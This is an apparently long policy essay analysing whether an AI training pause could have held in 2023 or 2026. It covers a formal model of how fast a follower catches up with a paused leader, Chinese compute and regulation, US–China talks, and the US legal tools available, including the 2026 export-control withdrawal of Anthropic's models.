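Companies also use models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model with a similar score, Claude Fable 5, only in June. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing before release, so release dates could understate their lead by about a month. During a pause on training, a company could still finish testing a model it had already trained and then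 release it. Its lead would therefore depend on all the models it had when training stopped, including unreleased ones.

A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or at what cost. If two countries had equally capable models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run far more copies.

### Why a lag is not a catch-up time

If the true lag is seven months, a follower will catch up with a paused leader in seven months only if it keeps up its previous speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that a follower that had been learning from the leader would slow down as it ran out of things to learn.

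In Gan's simplest model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If G is the gap and the leader has halted, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G<sub>0</sub> at the moment of the halt, the solution is

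G(t) = (G<sub>0</sub> + a/δ)e<sup>−δt</sup> − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which takes

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG<sub>0</sub>/a.

At the moment of the halt, u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion of the leader's work to its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplied 3.9/4.9 of the follower's progress, or about 80 per cent.

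To compare this with the lag, assume that the follower had been keeping pace until the halt. It was then advancing by a + δG<sub>0</sub> a month, so the gap represented G<sub>0</sub>/(a + δG<sub>0</sub>) months of progress. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

(1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u.

When diffusion is negligible, this ratio is close to 1 and the lag equals the catch-up time. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader, and at u = 3.9 it is almost exactly 2.

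Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of a follower and halts for six months. Without diffusion, the follower would need seven months to catch up, so the leader would restart one month ahead. With diffusion at u = 3.9, the follower would need about 14 months, and the leader would restart with 38 per cent of its original lead, equal to 2.7 months of progress at its pace before the pause.

The lead would also partly recover. Without diffusion, if both sides returned to their earlier speeds, the leader would stay one month ahead indefinitely. With diffusion, the follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead, so it advances more slowly at first and the gap widens again. In the same example, the gap would be back to about 84 per cent of its original size a year after the leader resumed.

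If the follower is only four months behind, then without diffusion it would catch up four months into the halt and be two months ahead by the end. With u = 3.9, it would take eight months to catch up, and the leader would still be about two weeks ahead when it restarted.

| Lag when the leader halts | Catch-up time, no diffusion | Diffusion supplies 58% of progress (u = 1.4) | Diffusion supplies 80% (u = 3.9) |
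|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 21 months | 28 months |

These figures only illustrate how a pause in 2023 might have worked. Gan built the model for a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and describes its numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. Nobody has measured u. Gan assumed, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, that a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months, then calculated how dependent the follower would have to be, which gave u = 3.9. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplied 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

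The year after GPT-4 offers a rough check on how much Chinese developers relied on diffusion, because the best American score barely rose. If diffusion had accounted for 80 per cent of their progress, they should have slowed sharply as they approached GPT-4's level. The best Chinese score rose by about 1.2 points a month from November 2023 to May 2024, and by about 1.0 a month from May to September, as Chinese models reached GPT-4's level and passed it. This suggests that diffusion mattered less than Gan assumes, but the evidence is weak because it rests on three models with imprecise scores, and by the summer of 2024 there were better American models than GPT-4 to learn from.

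In Gan's model, a leader could make a slowdown of the kind Dario Amodei proposes without losing its whole lead. The follower can overtake only a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research, which with u = 3.9 runs at about a fifth of the leader's normal speed. If the leader halved its pace, the gap would shrink towards 37 per cent of its original size but never close, whereas simple subtraction suggested that a six-month lead would be gone in a year. If the follower depended less on diffusion, the leader would have less room to slow down.

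### How much the follower can do alone

The simple formula assumes that the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research accelerates because the follower's computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. The follower can then catch up in less time than its original lag. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months.

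Chinese developers have much less computing power than that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts convert other chips to H100 equivalents by dividing their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. It expects the Chinese site to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

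Scott Alexander put total national computing power, which can't be judged from one site, at about ten to one in America's favour. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a tenth as much could do research at about 32 per cent of the leader's speed, compared with 13 per cent in Gan's main example. Gan's results for stronger rivals imply that, at the higher speed, a follower six months behind would catch up in roughly eight or nine months instead of 12. If Alexander's estimate is about right, a six-month lead would still outlast a six-month pause, but by less time than Gan's main example suggests.

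China is unlikely to close the hardware gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it, and Huawei cannot get much of this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over those two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is due to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these ratios shows that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would shrink from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times.

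Chinese companies can also buy American chips when the US government allows it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. How long China would take to catch up therefore depends partly on American export policy.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to power training runs. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is easier than training a new one, but moving that work to Chinese chips frees other chips for training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this claim and others in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware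 Claims*.

Poor software is one reason more companies have not switched to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use domestic ones at a higher cost.

A shortage of chips may slow a follower less than these ratios suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which was five months older. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used less than 1 per cent as much training compute as xAI, though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative. The comparison does not show how much of the saving came from DeepSeek's own ideas rather than other people's. In Gan's model, only DeepSeek's own ideas would keep coming at the same rate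 after the Americans stopped.

### How much the follower learns from the leader

Published research was probably the main way American advances reached Chinese laboratories in 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought those laboratories depended heavily on it. A pause on large training runs would not have withdrawn existing papers or stopped researchers from publishing more. But the supply of published research may have been shrinking anyway, because American companies were already becoming more secretive, as OpenAI's refusal to describe GPT-4 had shown.

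Chinese developers could study open-weight models directly. The pause would have allowed Meta's Llama 2, which was slightly better than any Chinese model on the index at the end of September 2023, so Chinese developers could have kept learning from a new American model while OpenAI and Google waited. By 2026, the leading American models were closed and the best open-weight ones were Chinese, so a Chinese developer at the frontier had less to gain from downloading American models.

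Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, has become more important. Anthropic says it has traced several such efforts to Chinese laboratories. According to scaling01, a developer can also benefit from using the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this contributes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, and scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that catching up is easier than leading, or that Chinese companies tune their models to the tests.

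A pause would not have stopped distillation. FLI wanted existing models to stay on the market, so Chinese developers could have kept querying GPT-4 throughout the six months. But a model trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers has less left to learn as it approaches GPT-4's level, as Gan's formula describes.

American companies could have extended their lead by sharing less. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the 12-month catch-up time by about three months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half months. Better security and limits on distillation would reduce diffusion, and chip restrictions would slow the follower's research. Gan does not estimate what these measures would cost or whether governments could achieve cuts of that size. The United States would not have needed them to stay ahead of China through a half-year pause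 in 2023, if GPT-4's long lead on the index is a fair guide, but it might need them for a pause of the same length in 2026.

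## Whether foreign developers would have had reason to stop

In 2023, most foreign developers were too far below GPT-4's level for a six-month limit to affect them, so their willingness to stop would have mattered only in a longer pause. Companies would have considered their customers and investors when deciding whether to stop. Their governments could have overruled that decision by forbidding larger training runs or by paying for them.

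### What companies stood to gain

If only one foreign company had carried on, it would eventually have had the best model on the market, and its American rivals could not legally have responded with a better one. Until then, OpenAI and Google would have kept selling their existing models, and a company with a weaker one would have had to compete on price or service. Chinese companies would have gained particularly little at home, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT and they competed mostly with one another.

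By 2026, a foreign developer that kept working through an American pause could have taken the lead much sooner. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American models while being free to download and "much cheaper to run". If American companies had stopped then, a Chinese company would have needed only a modest improvement to offer the best model at a low price.

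Foreign companies could also have attracted researchers and money. Even without a pause, three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Under a long US-only pause, a company like Mistral could have told recruits and investors that it was one of the few still free to build a model better than GPT-4. That claim would not have been very persuasive in 2023, when Mistral had yet to build anything close to GPT-4.

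Foreign developers who kept working could also have gained influence over technical standards. Businesses that build products on a model write software around it and adapt it to their own data, which makes switching expensive. A model can therefore become the standard choice without any official body selecting it. China has been seeking this kind of influence. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An American halt would have made it easier for China to gain this influence, though Meta could still have given away Llama 2 in 2023.

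Despite these gains, a follower would have lost a source of ideas once American companies had fewer new results to publish and fewer new models to release. It would have had to pay for experiments it could previously have skipped. In Li Gan's main example, a follower with nothing left to learn from the leader advances at only about a fifth of its earlier speed. A start-up living on investors' money might cut back if the same spending produced so much less progress. But it would still advance further than if it stopped, so the loss of American ideas would not make a halt attractive.

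A company might also have stopped because it feared what its next model would do. But it would have kept all the profit from a successful model while sharing the harm from a disastrous one with everyone else, so self-interest would have made it less cautious than the public would want. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi that "No company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to. He was talking about American companies, but Chinese ones have the same incentive.

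### What the Chinese government wanted

In 2017, more than five years before the letter, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan (2023) writes that the plan set off an explosion of activity in the industry. He also writes that AI leadership is one of the main goals of China's regulations, because the Communist Party sees technology as critical to economic growth and national power.

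The American export controls of October 2022 gave the Chinese government another reason to continue. They showed that Washington would withhold advanced chips, which made it risky to depend on American technology. According to Asia Times, the Chinese consensus in 2026 was that further restrictions would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip, which Chinese companies may buy under licence, and attributes it to their efforts to build their own chips. If he is right about the reason, Beijing will accept slower progress now so that it can be independent and compete better later.

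The terms of the 2023 letter should nevertheless have suited Beijing in the short run, because they would have held back Google but almost no Chinese developer. China could also have used the time to improve its chips, since the letter did not restrict making them. Even an indefinite limit would have let Chinese companies catch up with American ones, though not overtake them. Beijing therefore had some reason to accept a joint pause if its priority was parity, but it had reason to refuse anything longer than a few months if it was set on leading by 2030.

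Beijing also had its own reasons to hold AI back. Sheehan writes that the overriding goal of China's AI rules is to make the technology serve the party's agenda, above all its control of information. In his summary, the party believes a technology has to be tamed before it can be productive. A model whose answers its developer cannot predict is a problem for a government that censors the internet. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, published a few weeks after the letter, adds that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted to prevent technology companies from becoming a rival centre of power.

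It is harder to tell how much Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI itself. In 2018 Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and in 2021 an expert committee linked to the science ministry wrote that humans should keep control of AI. But Sheehan points out that the Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure". Xi's words could therefore express a concern about censorship or about human extinction.

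### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Twenty days after the letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. They required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and to ensure that their models' output was "true and accurate". Companies also had to assess their own systems' security and file details with a government registry of algorithms. Sheehan thought the training data standard might be impossible to meet with text taken from millions of websites, and described accurate output as an unsolved technical problem.

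Read literally, the draft would have kept every chatbot in China off the market. That went further than FLI, which wanted existing products to stay on sale, but the draft had a different purpose. It also required companies to "embody Core Socialist Values", and it set no limit on how capable a model could be, so a company could have complied with an extremely powerful model whose output reliably matched what the party wanted.

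Chinese scholars, companies and officials then argued over how to control content without crushing a young industry. The final version, published in July, was "significantly less restrictive", according to a note added to Sheehan's paper. Companies had to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data, whereas the draft had required them to guarantee it. The final version also exempted organisations that developed models without offering them to the public in China, though a pause on training would have had to cover them.

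The rules still affected companies. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators had approved it. The wait of more than five months was nearly as long as the pause FLI wanted. Baidu kept developing the underlying model during that time and released a stronger version in June.

The generative AI rules are good evidence that Beijing could restrain its companies. It had done so more harshly before, when it cancelled the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group after the founder of its affiliate Alibaba criticised the government. The rules are weaker evidence that Beijing would have wanted to restrain training. It relaxed its demands for political control when they threatened to hold back the industry, and it cared far more about political control than about anything in FLI's letter.

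A pause would also have required a new kind of regulation in China, because the country's existing rules focused on algorithms and content, while the FLI proposal depended on measuring computing power. When officials from the Cyberspace Administration first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail. Sheehan found no sign that Xi was directing AI regulation himself in 2023, although nobody would have made a decision against his wishes. An order to stop training would probably have needed Xi's personal support.

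Asia Society notes that the vague wording of Chinese rules lets officials enforce them selectively, in ways nobody can predict. A published Chinese ban on large training runs would therefore have reassured Washington less than an equivalent law in a country with independent courts.

### The Chinese response in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown, which gave Chinese commentators a concrete American plan to respond to. The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called it containment. They saw no real conflict between Amodei and American politicians who rejected any moratorium, because both wanted to keep America ahead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

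Ma argued that companies ask everyone to slow down when they are ahead but finding it harder to stay there. No head of a leading American laboratory signed the 2023 letter, when their lead over China was large, and several supported a slowdown in 2026, when that lead was small. This timing fits Ma's theory, but it fits Amodei's account equally well because models had also become much more dangerous by 2026.

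The charge of containment had some basis, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. From Beijing's point of view, his plan meant that American companies would choose to slow down while Chinese companies would be forced to. The 2023 letter did not ask for chip controls, so the Chinese reaction to Amodei is poor evidence of how Beijing would have answered an offer in which both countries accepted the same limit and America asked for nothing else.

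China's government was more guarded than these experts. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to talk of a slowdown by calling for open and inclusive development of AI and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo neither accepted nor explicitly refused a pause. Some Chinese academics were hopeful about cooperation more generally. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) had called the long-term prospects for working with America on AI "promising".

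### What the two governments wrote down

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the text of the results published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, commits the two countries to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published matching commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the Chinese ones. Both governments put these two measures in writing, so there is little doubt that they agreed on them, but neither measure limits what AI systems anyone may train.

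The two texts also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to treat one government's announcement of an agreement as proof that the other accepted it.

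Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious before the talks began. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and adding, "That is China's position also." But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi publicly urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, only Xi's more general view that the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep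 AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement, but Xinhua's account does not mention that either. On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

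By the end of 2026, Xi was publicly asking for more coordination on AI safety than Trump would accept. That does not mean Xi was willing to pause, since he could call for coordination at little risk while Trump was certain to refuse binding rules. Washington had also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which would have made any request for Chinese restraint look more like the containment that the Global Times described.

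### Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates

Britain had no independent company near GPT-4's level, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could have reached part of Google's work on Gemini. The government showed no wish to restrict that work. A week after the letter, it published a white paper that described its approach as "pro-innovation" and proposed no new AI law for the time being. Britain still took the risks seriously enough to host the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

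The United States, China, Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates all signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but none agreed to stop training such models. Governments can evidently accept much of FLI's description of the danger and still reject the pause it proposed.

France had a promising company to protect. In the same month as the summit, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and proposed codes of conduct instead. President Emmanuel Macron complained in December that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The law the EU passed in 2024 places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. They must test these models and report serious incidents,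 but may keep building them.

The Emirati state funded the Technology Innovation Institute, which did not need to satisfy private investors, so the higher cost of working without American ideas would have deterred it less. But the Emirates depended on American chips. The state-backed company G42 gave up Chinese equipment as it sought closer ties with American suppliers, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The Emirati government might have stopped at Washington's request, even if it saw no other reason to.

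### Whether companies and researchers move

Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would drive researchers and training runs abroad. Companies' responses to other rules only partly support this prediction. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline that spring, and OpenAI changed its privacy practices and restored the service in about a month. Mistral stayed in Paris after the AI Act became law.

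These companies had good reason to put up with the rules, which let them keep building and selling models. A ban on their most important work would have given them a much stronger motive to leave. Scientists have occasionally moved for similar reasons. In 2001, when American federal funding for embryonic stem cell research was in doubt, the biologist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge, where the rules were more permissive. We cannot infer from one well-known departure how many AI researchers would have moved, particularly if they expected the pause to end in six months.

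Computing work can move abroad more easily than people can. Chinese companies have responded to American chip controls by renting processors in other countries, and the restrictions that the US Commerce Department introduced in November 2026 covered overseas data centres used by Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, also moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, when American investment rules and chip controls were making it harder to operate from China. Belrose's prediction about remote training therefore has better support than the prediction that many researchers would emigrate.

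### What would count as willingness to pause

Speeches about safety and human control are weak evidence that a government would restrain its developers, because it gives up nothing by making them. The Bletchley signatories show how little such statements may change. Stronger evidence would be a government stopping one of its own developers from training a model that its other rules allowed. In China, an obvious sign would be ending the exemption for unreleased models, at least for those trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

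Companies could also provide evidence by postponing a planned training run for safety reasons while their rivals continued. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small American example. A similar delay at Moonshot or DeepSeek would be informative, unless a shortage of chips explained it. A government could provide evidence by using the new incident channel to report a serious accident at one of its own laboratories. It would be giving a rival embarrassing information, which it would have to do regularly under any pause that others could check.

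The clearest evidence of whether China would join a pause would be its response to a written American offer to stop at a stated limit, from a stated date, if China did the same. Washington made no such offer in 2023 or at the 2026 summits, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Michelle Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If Xi rejected an equal limit that came without new chip controls, there would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's view that China is very unlikely to join a pause.

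## What American law could enforce at home and abroad

John Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted in 2023 that the US government could enforce a pause even on American companies. In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings, he argued that no federal or state agency had clear authority to order one and that Congress's power to do so had limits. He expected an immediate court challenge, partly on free speech grounds, and thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. He also noted that an American moratorium would have no force abroad.

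### Ordering a halt at home

Later events have supported Villasenor's point about agencies. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, nearly five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, but he did not claim the power to forbid such runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old laws. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating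 open-weight models. An agency that tried to halt training under a general consumer protection law would face the same difficulty.

Congress is in a much stronger position. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states, and in Gonzales v. Raich (2005) the Supreme Court allowed it to ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Congress could more easily justify regulating a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars and produces something to sell nationwide.

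The free speech question is still open. Villasenor thought there was a good but untested argument that a company with lawfully obtained data has a First Amendment right to train a model on it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are speech. Even if they are, the government could sometimes restrict them. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court upheld it because it served national security and did not target particular opinions. A limit on training compute would not target particular opinions either.

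Even a weak legal challenge could have defeated a six-month pause. If a judge had suspended the pause while considering the case, the six months might have ended before the government won.

On detection, Villasenor contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and have few other uses, whereas data and computing power are "readily accessible". They are accessible enough for training small models, but much less so for training the models the letter would have stopped. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 days. Matching the estimated total used to train GPT-4 in that time would therefore take about 6,000 of these chips and cost more than $40 million at 2023 rental prices. Few organisations could obtain that many chips without their supplier knowing who they were.

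Villasenor expected the government to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, and he saw no easy way to identify the companies that would have to do so. But in 2023 only a handful were near the limit, and officials could have asked chip sellers and cloud providers to name their largest customers. The list would have grown later as training became more efficient. A California law of September 2025 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, which makes it easier for people inside these companies to speak up.

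### Agreements between rivals

The companies could have agreed among themselves to pause, without relying on government authority, but that agreement might have been illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to train better models would restrict what each could later offer its customers.

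In 1969, the Justice Department challenged a similar agreement when it sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies settled. AI companies could argue that they were delaying a dangerous product rather than a beneficial one, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. In 1978, it ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify their agreement on the grounds that competition itself was dangerous.

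Each company can still legally decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, and rivals can jointly ask Congress for a moratorium. They can usually develop safety standards together, though a standard that no company can yet meet would start to look like an agreement to stop. If Congress ordered them to stop, complying would not be a conspiracy. Villasenor found it ironic that the Federal Trade Commission, which exists partly to protect competition, might have to make companies act "in lockstep".

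The Defense Production Act offers a possible route between a private agreement and a new law. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the president sponsors to deal with a threat to national defence. A president who wanted a pause could try to use it without waiting for Congress, although no company would have to join.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licensing requirement. As Just Security pointed out, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law to create one lawfully.

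Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

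The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but nobody had used one so broadly. The regulation behind this letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered Canadians and even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

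Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over such access, and this suggests that the department did not already have it.

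The department's best reply may be that access to Fable 5 allows distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to examine them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

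The government influenced other companies without needing to win in court. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of the models.

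Adam Conner (2026) likewise calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had made the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, arguing that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other frontier developer and that secrecy would let a president favour some companies over others. His account of the pressure is plausible, but it is unclear how much of OpenAI's cooperation came from fear, because the company may also have shared the government's concern about what its model could do.

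### Release and training

Even if the courts had upheld the June letter, the government could not have used it to order a pause. Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. An American company that trains a model in Texas, with American staff and its own chips, exports nothing until it gives someone else access. Anthropic could have kept training Fable 5's successor throughout the withdrawal.

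Control over releases also does not address some of the danger. Dario Amodei's main worry in 2026 was that companies would use their models to build better ones, which a company can do without releasing anything. Delaying a release might reduce the money available for the next training run, but it might also free chips that would otherwise serve customers.

Export law could interfere with training by restricting a company's foreign employees. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concedes that giving a foreign employee direct access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. If the department required a licence for every such employee, a laboratory that depended on foreign researchers might have to stop some of its work. But a laboratory with enough American researchers could continue, and the foreign researchers might leave to work abroad.

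In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed stopping training while leaving existing products on sale, whereas the Commerce Department removed products from sale without restricting training.

There is little evidence of how much harm the withdrawal did. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June, when a second letter exempted them and certain "trusted partners". Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, said the order threatened its existence, but it was seeking an urgent court order and had reason to describe the harm as strongly as it could. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk analysis firm RANE, warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models, but this was a forecast made while the controls were still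 in force. This evidence is not a reliable guide to how much harm a six-month training pause would do.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would give the government power it lacks over AI training. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

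The pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would last until a new cabinet-level department was operating and had set rules for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Federal agencies often take more than a year to write major rules, so the pause could outlast the American lead in AI.

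The ban would apply to any person or entity, not just the largest companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill, notes that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even for internal use. Covering internal use would close the gap left by controls on release. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason adds that the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

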